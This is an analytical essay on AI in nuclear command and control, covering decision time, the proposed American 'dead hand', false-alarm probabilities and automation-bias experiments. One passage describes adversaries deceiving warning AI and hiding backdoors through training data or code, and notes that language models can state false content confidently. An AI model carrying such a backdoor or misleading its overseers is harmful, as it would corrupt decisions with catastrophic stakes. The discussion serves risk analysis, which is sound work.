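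**Communications.** Major General Ty Neuman, who was in charge of strategic plans at Air Force Global Strike Command, proposed at the 2025 conference that AI choose the fastest and most secure path for a message from the national leadership to the forces. He argued that signals would travel in a hundred directions and that no human operator could tell which routes were compromised. He also wanted a person in the loop because the data given to the AI might be corrupted. But an operator who cannot judge the routes will find it hard to check the AI's choice. Crews could more easily check whether an order they receive is genuine, as they already do.

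### How close each use is to a launch

Lin gives six conditions that make a use of AI less risky:

- The stakes are low.
- Businesses use AI for something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- There is a clear right answer to compare it with.
- The rest of the system can work without it.
- Safeguards can limit the harm if it fails.

Lin does not combine these conditions into a score, because they measure different things, but he thinks a use makes more sense the more of them it meets. The table lists the functions in rough order of closeness to a launch decision, starting with the farthest. Lin discusses some of these functions himself, and the assessments of the rest apply his conditions.

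| Function | Evidence of use | Reasons for lower risk | Reasons for higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Deployed in the US Air Force; no named system in NC3 | Low stakes; businesses do it; failures are easy to identify | A missed fault could matter in a crisis |
| Staff vetting and access | Deployed for US security clearances; proposed for nuclear staff | People can review each concern | It is hard to prove that someone was a danger |
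| Cybersecurity | Under way in American NC3 | Businesses do it | A fast attack leaves little time for review |
| Intelligence analysis | Deployed in conventional operations | Often time for review | No clear way to check a judgement about intentions |
| Target planning before a war | Deployed in conventional planning; an aim for nuclear planning | Time for review; planners can measure results | High stakes |
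| Warning and tracking | Pathfinder deployed at NORAD; missile-identification software in development | Missile tests provide some data for checking | High stakes; minutes for review |
| Decision support in a crisis | In development | Advisers can still brief the president without it | High stakes; no clear right answer; little time |
| Sending the order | Proposed | Businesses route messages automatically; crews can authenticate orders | High stakes; very little time |
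| Deciding to launch | No serious proposal, according to Lin | None | Fails almost every condition |

A task's distance from the launch decision is only a rough guide to its risk. Intelligence analysis may take place weeks before a crisis, but a wrong judgement about an adversary's intentions could affect how leaders interpret every later warning. The launch order is sent after the president has decided, so a transmission error is more likely to delay a genuine order than to start a war by mistake.

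The data an AI system receives also matter. Lin argues that an AI system combining all the warning data in November 1979 would almost certainly have mistaken the simulated attack for a real one. This assumes that the system would have received only simulated sensor data, but the real satellites and radars showed no launches.

### The United States in 2026

Strategic Command has become much more open about wanting AI. Mishra and Reiner note that the Pentagon's 2018 nuclear policy review did not directly mention it. In 2025 Cotton told Congress that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and that people would keep authority over it. Mishra and Reiner see this as a sign that integration is gaining momentum.

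The same testimony suggests that much work remained. Cotton said the command needed data scientists with AI expertise, and described opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting" AI in the nuclear systems architecture. Neuman's remarks that year were also about the next generation of NC3.

Replacing old equipment gives the military an opportunity to add AI. In a January paper, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) argues that a successful modernisation must include AI, but also warns that moving from analogue to digital equipment creates new vulnerabilities. In another paper, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*, it expects AI's role to grow first in early-warning sensors and decision support. These are among the uses that meet the fewest of Lin's conditions.

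In June 2026 Scharre and Depp judged that integrating AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Department of Defense, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work. Three months later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, reported in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that integration was under way, with AI already moving into uses including intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support.

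The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Scharre and Depp described one department's priorities and noted that nuclear work had not stopped. The Nuclear Threat Initiative covered all nuclear-armed states and a much wider set of systems, including those that shape the information leaders receive. The same intelligence software could therefore count as ordinary military AI in the first account and as part of the nuclear system in the second.

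Scharre and Depp differ in emphasis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which calls AI's role in nuclear operations "an emerging reality" and notes that many of these uses have already appeared in Ukraine and Iran. Those are conventional wars, so they show that armed forces have the tools, but not that nuclear commanders rely on them. Scharre and Depp's judgement is more useful for estimating how much the Pentagon is doing specifically for nuclear operations. But even if nuclear AI is a low priority, AI can still affect nuclear decisions, because a president may rely on intelligence that AI helped to produce for other purposes.

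Cotton recognised this problem in 2024, when he called for research into the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes" and into errors that spread from one AI model to another (*AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI used inside and outside the nuclear command system could give leaders false confidence in their information.

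Secrecy makes it impossible to say how far the use of AI in nuclear command has gone. The public cannot see how nuclear AI tools perform in tests, or whether their output reaches the people who brief the president. The military may also have programs that it has not named publicly. Officials asking for money have a reason to emphasise what AI might do, so their public statements can be exaggerated.

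### Russia, China, Britain and France

There is good evidence of automation in Russian nuclear command, but hardly any of AI. Ryabikhin reports that Russia planned to introduce a new command system after 2016 that could send orders directly to missile launchers and change the targets of modern missiles in flight. The system would carry out orders faster without requiring machine learning.

In December 2025, Podvig reported in the newsletter *Russian Nuclear Forces* that only one of Russia's early-warning satellites appeared to be working, though he later wrote that the others might not have failed. If most have failed, crews would often have only radar data, and better software could not replace the missing satellite observations.

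China publishes little about its nuclear command system. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) describes both China and the United States as opaque about AI's role in their systems. Nazir and Imtiaz cite a February 2026 analysis by SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, which documents Chinese work on AI for managing warships and on large language models for evaluating threats. This work shows that China is interested in military AI that could be useful for nuclear warning, but it doesn't show that China has put AI in its warning systems.

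Lin quotes promises of human control from Britain and France but no descriptions of AI in use. Britain has promised to keep political control of its nuclear weapons in human hands "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which neither confirms nor rules out such use. Israel has never officially acknowledged having nuclear weapons. Mishra and Reiner note that it has used AI to identify targets in Gaza, but this was a conventional military use, and there is no public evidence that these systems have a nuclear role.

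## Does automation give leaders more time or less?

American officers who want AI in nuclear command often give speed as the reason. TWZ reported that Major General Neuman said at the 2025 conference that speed was "probably the most critical thing", because future command systems will have so much data to process. Supporters expect faster processing to give a president more time to think, but critics expect machines to speed up the whole crisis, so that leaders have to act sooner.

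### Before and after a launch

Horowitz and colleagues argued in 2019 that automation can give leaders more time. If computers process warnings quickly and orders reach the forces quickly, a leader can spend more of the available minutes weighing ambiguous information. But they warned that a launch process with fewer steps has fewer safeguards against accidents and misuse.

Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, argues the opposite about a conventional war between nuclear powers. If one side's AI lets it decide and act at "machine speed", the other must keep up or be at a disadvantage. Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, worries that commanders would struggle to control AI-assisted weapons that act and react rapidly to one another. According to CNAS (2021), a US think tank, some Chinese scholars call the point at which combat outpaces human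 control a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar".

In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), a commentary for the US research organisation RAND, Burgess Laird adds that a state might strike first if it feared that a sudden, very fast attack by autonomous weapons would leave it fighting with badly damaged forces. Once fighting began, its leaders might have no time to exchange signals with the enemy or consider a diplomatic way out.

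These arguments are compatible because they are mostly about different periods. Horowitz and colleagues discuss the minutes after sensors detect a launch, while Chyba and Laird discuss the crisis or conventional war that might lead to one. Software could therefore give a president a few more minutes to judge a warning and also make the warning more likely to come during a fast-moving war. Johnson, who thinks AI in strategic decisions would be destabilising overall, accepts that better communications and a clearer picture of events might give commanders more time in a crisis.

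Automation could also save time long before any missile is launched. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, gives an example from 1962. American intelligence had photographs of the Soviet cargo ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had ended. During the crisis, American commanders planned to bomb and invade Cuba without knowing that the photographs pointed to nuclear warheads there. Software that connected such evidence could have given President Kennedy days or weeks to consider it.

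Preparing options in minutes rather than hours, as General Cotton hopes to do, would also matter most in a slow crisis, because in a mass attack the president would choose from plans the military had already prepared.

### The arithmetic of decision time

For an attack by missile, decision time can be written as a subtraction:

**Decision time = missile flight time − detection − assessment − briefing − transmission − launch margin**

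Transmission is the time needed to send the order. The launch margin is the time crews need to carry it out before the attack destroys their missiles. The table uses invented, rounded figures to illustrate the formula. In the columns marked "faster", software halves the time for assessment and briefing.

| Minutes | 30-minute flight | 30-minute flight, faster | 15-minute flight | 15-minute flight, faster |
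|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Detection | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Assessment | −3 | −1.5 | −3 | −1.5 |
| Briefing | −5 | −2.5 | −5 | −2.5 |
| Transmission | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Launch margin | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| **Left for the decision** | **10** | **14** | **−5** | **−1** |

The software gives the president 40 percent more time when the incoming missiles take 30 minutes to arrive. If they take 15 minutes, the deadline for sending the launch order passes before the briefing ends, even with the software, so the president cannot launch the threatened missiles before the attack arrives. Submarines could still retaliate afterwards.

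Software can save processing time, but it cannot lengthen an enemy missile's flight. With a 15-minute flight, even if assessment and briefing took no time, the president would have only three minutes to decide, without an assessment or a briefing. Halving the time for assessment, briefing and transmission instead would leave a minute and a half.

The real savings would probably be smaller than in this example. According to Johnson, NORAD's operators already have less than three minutes to assess a warning, so there is little left to cut. Much of the time before a president's briefing is spent reaching the president and advisers by telephone, which faster data processing would not change. Software also cannot help a radar detect a missile before it rises above the radar's horizon.

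The timing of the extra minutes also matters. Faster assessment and briefing would let the president start deliberating earlier, before radars had confirmed the attack. In Blair's timetable, the president's briefing ends ten minutes after the launch, just as radar data start to arrive. If it ended at minute six, the president would have four more minutes to gather advice and ask questions, but only satellite evidence during that time. Faster transmission or launch preparation would instead move the president's deadline later, when the evidence was better.

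### How leaders could lose the saved minutes

A faster system does not necessarily give leaders longer to decide. If software saved four minutes, military planners might use them to add another procedure or set an earlier deadline for the president's order. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. Horowitz and colleagues think leaders were comfortable with this partly because computers could reportedly restore the targets in ten seconds. That speed made a reassuring gesture easier, but it did not give either president more time to judge a warning.

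Leaders might also spend any time automation saves on reading. O'Brien reports that in 2014 the US Navy was using as little as 5 percent of the data its sensors collected, and that only about a fifth of what its analysts retrieved was relevant to their task. Software could filter out the irrelevant data, or it could give decision-makers more to absorb. Johnson (2021) warns in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* that too much information and unfamiliar technology make people more likely to rely on quick, intuitive judgements. A president could therefore think less carefully even with more time to decide.

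An adversary's response could cancel out the gain. Chyba cites the arms control specialist Joshua Pollack, who writes that the Chinese military believes it is losing decision time, and that this has encouraged it to discuss keeping its forces on higher alert. American hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, are one possible cause of that belief. Chyba doubts that they would arrive sooner than existing missiles, but a state that overestimates a threat can still give itself less time to decide.

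The last danger is that leaders feel they have to delegate to AI. Chyba thinks that even if people remain in charge, they may feel they have no choice but to trust a system that has processed more data than they can check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports a similar concern from a workshop of 30 nuclear and AI specialists, that AI analysis could encourage leaders to decide faster and so speed up a conflict. Competition adds to the pressure, and Neuman said that if the military did not consider AI, "then we're going to lose".

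Horowitz and colleagues expect states that doubt they could retaliate to be the most willing to accept risky automation. A more recent paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), argues that both technological progress and beliefs about that progress can affect how much risk states take when they add AI to nuclear systems.

None of these losses is inevitable. A government could reserve the saved minutes for deliberation, limit what appears in the briefing and train leaders to use the time. But it would have to choose to do so, because the software alone does not determine who gets the extra time.

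### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

The most extreme response to shrinking decision time is to make the decision before a crisis begins. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that the United States might need an AI system, with responses chosen in advance, that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces". Both had worked on nuclear matters for the US government or military, but they were not describing official policy.

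Lowther and McGiffin start from what they call attack-time compression. Bombers gave hours of warning, and missiles had already cut that to minutes. Lowther and McGiffin feared that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would cut it further, and quoted a RAND engineer who said that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. They reasoned that deterrence might fail if an enemy thought it could destroy the American command system before the president responded.

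Lowther and McGiffin also considered three other responses:

- The United States could build forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways.
- It could adopt a policy of attacking first when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to strike.
- It could place missiles near its adversaries' borders, so that they faced the same time pressure and had a reason to negotiate.

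They said that each option had serious drawbacks and that they mainly wanted to make the government address the problem. They also acknowledged that AI might reduce the time pressure only "to a small degree".

*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) described the system in more detail. Soon after an election, the president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would process warning data faster and remind the president of the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, the software would match the attack to one of those responses and authorise the launch. A president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary, in the hope of deterring an attack.

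Lowther and McGiffin are right that presidents should prepare. They point out that presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president might face these decisions for the first time during a real attack. But a president could rehearse decisions and record preferences without any automatic launch system.

Automatic mode avoids a negative decision time by leaving no decision to make after an attack is detected. A president choosing in peacetime would have far longer to think, but could not know whether a future warning was true or what had led to it. Field (2019) notes in *Strangelove redux* that the American system, unlike the Soviet Perimeter, would not necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion. A false alarm could therefore start a war if the software classified it as a real attack.

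Lowther and McGiffin propose to prevent this by giving each AI task to several algorithms of different designs and having a person step in unless they all agree. This would catch some errors, but it might miss one in data that all the algorithms used. The person who stepped in would also need time to decide, and the system was supposed to remove that need.

Critics also dispute that decision time is shrinking in the way Lowther and McGiffin describe. O'Brien writes that Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic glider launched by a rocket, is slower over a long route than an ordinary long-range missile and would give leaders more warning. Its manoeuvres would make its target harder to predict, but the president could still learn how many weapons were coming. Chyba notes that warheads from ordinary missiles already re-enter the atmosphere at up to 29,000 kilometres an hour. He also cites the Chinese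 nuclear expert Li Bin, who says a US submarine missile fired from 4,000 kilometres away would arrive in about 14 minutes.

Cruise missiles fired from near the coast are a more serious problem, but an old one, as O'Brien notes. AI would not necessarily solve it, because an automatic system cannot respond before impact to a missile that no sensor has detected. The argument for faster processing therefore weakens as weapons become stealthier.

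O'Brien also doubts that a computer could interpret a nuclear crisis reliably. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned AI's success at the board game Go, but both Go players can see every piece. In a war, the enemy would feed false information to American sensors and attack the satellites and communication links. Michael Horowitz, whom Field interviewed, pointed out that no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so developers would have to train an early-warning system entirely on simulated attacks.

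Horowitz mainly replied that the United States can cope with changes in the speed of an attack because it can always retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin object that a second strike comes only after a first strike has landed. That is true, but firing sooner would not stop the warheads already on their way. An automatic system would save lives mainly by deterring an attack, and the United States can already threaten retaliation with its submarines. To justify the proposal, its supporters therefore need to show that an enemy doubts that threat and would believe the automatic one. Lowther and McGiffin assert that confidence in American retaliation is weakening, but give little evidence of what Russian or Chinese leaders believe.

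Chyba adds that such a system would probably meet the conditions of Perrow's normal accident theory.

### What wargames have measured

In a wargame, people play leaders or commanders in an invented conflict, and researchers study their choices. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes the most relevant game, which involved AI and autonomous weapons in a conventional conflict. The researchers found that the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players did not intend. Players also changed how much independence they gave their machines to show resolve, which suggests that leaders might delegate to send a message as well as to save time.

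This finding supports the argument that machine speed can make a crisis harder to control, but it is weak evidence about nuclear decisions. RAND called the work exploratory, recommended more games and limited the subject to conventional crises. Researchers would have to repeat the same scenario with slower weapons to find out how much of the escalation was due to speed. Laird helped write the report, so his commentary is not independent support for it. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, also discusses this game in an article on AI and deterrence, but that discussion relies on the same experiment.

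Later work has more players but addresses a different question. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) had 107 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then compared their choices with those of language models. This shows how people and models differ, but not what happens when people have less time.

More generally, War on the Rocks (2026) points out that games can't be checked against real nuclear wars between states, because there have been none, and that researchers sometimes play a game only once or twice. Games are better for finding ways a crisis could go wrong than for estimating how often it would.

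None of these studies measured how much four extra minutes would help a president. An experiment could give similar groups of experienced officials the same ambiguous warning and vary only the time they had to respond. Some groups could receive the extra minutes before radar confirmation and others afterwards. Researchers could record how often each group ordered a launch, whether people used the time to question the evidence, and whether they asked to wait. A further test could give both sides faster software to see whether they kept the extra time for deciding or acted sooner. AI could plausibly improve decisions by saving minutes, and faster adversaries could plausibly cancel the benefit, but neither claim has been tested.

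### Adding time without software

Governments can also give leaders more time to decide by changing their plans and forces. Several of these changes could add far more than four minutes because they push back or remove the deadline for launching.

| Change | Effect on decision time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop relying on launch on warning | Leaders can wait to see whether any warheads land | An attack could destroy missiles in silos |
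| Delay carrying out an early decision | There is time to discover a false alarm before missiles leave | Critics fear weaker deterrence |
| Put land-based missiles on roads or railways | Fewer missiles are lost if leaders wait | High cost; the missiles must stay hidden |
| Add mobile command posts and backup links | Leaders have less reason to fear losing contact with the forces | An enemy may attack these too |
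| Refuel the president's aircraft in flight | The president has extra hours in a safer place | The president must reach the aircraft first |
| Keep missile submarines away from the other side's coast | Missiles take longer to arrive | Both countries must comply and trust each other to do so |

Retired US admiral James Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, argues that a delayed response option would make everyone safer. "Decide under attack" is one such option. It keeps the early decision that supporters of prompt launch want, while allowing time for evidence to emerge that the warning was false.

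O'Brien proposes refuelling Air Force One, mobile command posts and backup equipment as affordable and well-understood alternatives to an automatic launch system. He also suggests letters of last resort, which are instructions carried on missile submarines in case the government is destroyed. A president who knew that the submarines could still act would have less reason to order a launch before dying. The letters, like the automatic system, would fix a decision before anyone knew how the war had started, but people on the submarine could look for signs of what had happened before they fired.

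Waiting has drawbacks. Lowther and McGiffin warn that an attack could kill the country's leaders and damage both its nuclear forces and the links to them. A policy of waiting would also give up some deterrence, which is why Chambers and colleagues wanted to keep prompt launch. These objections are strongest for a state with a fragile command system or few weapons that could survive an attack, and weaker for the United States because it has submarines.

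The Federation of American Scientists found no known US guidance for comparing AI with other ways of adding decision time, and recommended making that comparison before adopting AI. There are also options besides software and changes in posture. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that long-flying drones could replace lost satellite links, and that automated networks could repair themselves after an attack. These systems might not speed up the processing of a warning, but if they made leaders confident that an order would still get through after an attack, leaders could wait before deciding.

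## Would AI mean fewer false alarms, and would people question it?

Extra minutes help a leader only if someone can use them to check whether a warning is true. AI might make warnings more accurate, but attacks are so rare that, in calm times, most alarms from even a very accurate system would be false. People would have to recognise those alarms as false, but experiments show that many people accept wrong advice from a machine.

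### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one of every 1,000 days without an attack. Suppose also that in calm times the chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 100,000. Over 100,000 days, or about 270 years, the sensor would give about 100 false alarms, roughly one every three years, and would probably detect one real attack. About 1% of its alarms would therefore be real.

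Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the exact figure:

**Chance that an alarm is real = (*d* × *p*) / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))**

Here *p* is the chance of an attack before the alarm, *d* is the share of attacks that the sensor detects, and *f* is its false alarm rate. With *p* = 0.00001, *d* = 0.99 and *f* = 0.001, the chance that an alarm is real is 0.0098, or about 1%. The table applies the same rule to other situations, using two sensors of equal quality whose errors are unrelated.

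| Situation | Chance of an attack before the alarm | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, one sensor | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| Crisis, one sensor | 1 in 100 | 91% |
| Calm, two sensors agree | 1 in 100,000 | 91% |
| Crisis, two sensors agree | 1 in 100 | 99.99% |
| Crisis, one sensor gives an alarm and the other detects nothing | 1 in 100 | 9% |

The single sensor works equally well in a calm period and in a crisis. Its alarm is far more believable in a crisis only because an attack was already more likely. That starting probability is a political judgement, and nobody can measure it. If leaders put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100 when it was really 1 in 10,000, they would think an alarm was 91% likely to be real instead of 9%.

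The last row shows that detecting nothing can be very informative. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, calculate that the Japanese fleet's radio silence before the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor carried considerable information, which American analysts misinterpreted. In a missile warning, the absence of a radar echo is strong evidence against an attack, but only if the radar is working and the missiles should already have risen above its horizon.

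AI could improve these odds mainly by reducing false alarms. If it cut them to a tenth, an alarm from one sensor in calm times would have about a 9% chance of being real. If it cut them to a hundredth, the chance would be about 50%. Detecting every attack instead of 99% of them would make almost no difference to that chance.

Making a system less sensitive also reduces false alarms, but it causes the system to miss more real attacks. American operators can already adjust this balance, and someone would still have to choose it with an AI system. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, the right balance depends on how harmful each error would be and how much warning a response needs.

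### When one program combines the sensors

The second sensor helps this much only if its errors are unrelated to the first one's. If one AI system reads the data from both and reports a single verdict, an error in that system can make it look as if both sensors have detected an attack.

| How often the program falsely reports that both sensors agree | Chance that a calm-time alarm is real |
|---|---|
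| Never | 91% |
| Once in 1,000,000 periods | 83% |
| Once in 100,000 periods | 47% |
| Once in 10,000 periods | 9% |
| Once in 1,000 periods | 1% |

A program that made this error once in 1,000 periods would cancel the whole benefit of having a second sensor. It would be no less accurate than either sensor alone, so comparing it with a single sensor might not reveal the problem.

Using separate AI systems for the satellites and the radars would not necessarily restore the independence of their warnings. If developers trained both systems on the same simulated attacks, both could learn the same mistakes.

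### What learning systems could add, and where they could fail

A system that learns from data can find patterns nobody wrote into a rule and search many more sources than a crew could. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data to find connections analysts might miss.

Participants in a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) workshop on nuclear command broadly agreed that AI was already part of early warning and signal processing (FAS, 2025). A separate FAS paper describes the AI in early-warning sensors as "simpler forms", which may mean fixed rules rather than software that learns.

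As with the proposed American "dead hand", developers would have no data from real attacks to train the system on. Missile tests and space launches provide data on single missiles, but not on hundreds of missiles arriving with decoys while some sensors are damaged. A system could do very well on simulated attacks and still fail when a real attack, or an unusual natural event, differed from the simulations.

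Simulated training data can also make a system overconfident. Developers might train it on equal numbers of attacks and ordinary days so that it has enough data on each. If its estimates in real use were still based on attacks being as common as ordinary days, it would rate an alarm from the sensor in the example as 99.9% likely to be real, when the right figure in calm times would be 1%. Developers can correct for this, but only by supplying their own estimate of how likely an attack is.

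Testing cannot easily settle whether such a system is good enough. To show with 95% confidence that it gives fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 days, engineers would have to run it for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without one. They could run millions of simulated days instead, but these would test it only in conditions that someone thought to simulate.

An enemy can also deceive an AI system deliberately and choose when to cause an error, so a false alarm rate that engineers measured in peacetime would be a poor guide to the rate in a crisis. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that training a neural network on deceptive examples made it somewhat harder to fool, but that there was no known solution. The Federation of American Scientists adds that attackers could hide a "backdoor" in a system through its training data or code, and that such tampering could spread unnoticed because large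 AI models are so complex.

The Federation of American Scientists warns that generative AI, which produces text or images, can also present false content with confidence. A language model that summarised warning data could therefore introduce an error even if every sensor worked correctly, and the summary might read as smoothly as an accurate one.

### How readily people accept a machine's advice

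Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead to errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have good reason to think it is reliable. Either could be disastrous in nuclear warning, since a crew might believe a false alarm or dismiss a true one.

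Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on this in a military setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they saw a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds.

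In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. In the remaining rounds, participants received no advice.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, so they changed their answers more often when it disagreed. After advice from an AI, those who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. People who had done badly in the practice rounds relied on the AI more.

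Horowitz and Kahn see this as evidence that knowing a little about AI makes people overconfident in it. The pattern is plausible, but the advice was often right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The experiment is better evidence of who relies on AI than of how often relying on it causes errors.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured errors more directly. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. Among only the trials where the advice was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

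The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, whether human or AI, was well tested, while testing made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better judgement, but they did not test this. The cadets knew more about AI than the public, took part three years later and scored much higher in practice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but the groups could have differed in other ways.

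The experiment is less informative about undue distrust. Kahn and colleagues report undue distrust in about 45% of trials in both groups, but they counted every trial in which someone kept their first answer after correct advice. This would include people who felt sure of that answer. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, which in early warning would mean missing an attack because the software gave no alarm.

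In a simulation of drone strikes, people deferred to AI far more often. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its mark and had to remember whether it contained enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, not much better than guessing.

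The results probably differ partly because the cadets could check the advice, while people in the drone simulation could rely only on a fading memory. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify. A warning officer with a separate radar display is more like the cadets, and a president who receives a single probability is more like the people in the drone simulation.

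Professional experience reduces people's tendency to accept wrong suggestions from AI but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

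A more accurate system can make its remaining errors more dangerous. In a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The same could happen in nuclear warning if software removed most of the false alarms that give crews reason to doubt the system.

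Senior officers also say they trust AI more when it is more precise. Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 for *AI, trust, and the war room*. On a scale from zero to one, their trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise AI and 0.59 for the least precise. They also trusted AI more when it left some control to people and was subject to international rules. These answers suggest that officers' trust in AI is conditional, but the survey measured attitudes, not what officers would do when an AI system was wrong.

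The experiment that most resembles nuclear warning comes from an undergraduate thesis, which Tao describes in *AI-nuclear integration*. In the experiment, 113 people faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. They had one minute and 45 seconds in each crisis to study 25 warning signs, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. They learned the outcome of the first four crises. In the fifth, the signs did not suggest a high risk, but an AI assessment put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a strike.

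In the fifth crisis, 31.4% of people whose AI had been reliable in the first four chose to strike, compared with 8.8% of people who had no AI. This is direct evidence that AI advice can outweigh reassuring data that people can read for themselves. But each group had only a few dozen people, most of whom had no relevant expertise. No group had a human adviser, so people might have been just as willing to follow a confident analyst.

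These experiments could overstate or understate the danger. Participants knew nobody would die, whereas real officers might check more carefully. But real officers could also be tired and frightened, and might have years of good experience with a system rather than a few minutes.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews using Patriot, a largely automated air defence system, shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Patriot's computers had classified the Tornado as a missile designed to home in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

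The British inquiry found that the Tornado's flight path fitted the computer's broad criteria for such a missile, and that the aircraft did not answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly forces. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had covered generic threats but had not focused on identifying false alarms. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software.

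Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. The automated system erred first, and the established practice of relying on its automatic settings made the error harder to stop. The organisation had taught the crews to work this way, so they were not simply careless. Kahn and colleagues argue similarly that if commanders tell staff in written procedures to trust an AI system more than its accuracy justifies, the fault lies with the commanders, and training individual operators to be more critical may not help.

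The base rate mattered here too. The Iraqi air force was not flying, so almost every aircraft over Iraq was friendly, and even a small error rate could produce more false targets than real ones. Nuclear warning has a more extreme version of this problem, but also more safeguards. A Patriot crew could fire within a minute on its own judgement, while an American nuclear warning has to pass through several centres and reach the president.

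Undue distrust has also killed people. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement. Simply making crews more sceptical could have prevented the Patriot accidents but made this one more likely.

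### What might make people check

In Tao's experiment, a third group saw the AI make an obvious mistake in one of the first four crises. Only 9.1% chose to strike in the fifth, almost the same as among people without AI. Seeing the AI fail therefore seems to have removed the effect of its advice. But the advice in the fifth crisis was misleading, so the result does not show whether they would also have ignored a correct warning.

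Telling people to be sceptical works less well. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people classify images with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice became less accurate partway through. Participants told to remain sceptical and review every piece of advice did worse than those given neutral instructions. A general warning does not help people tell good advice from bad, but practice with specific failures might.

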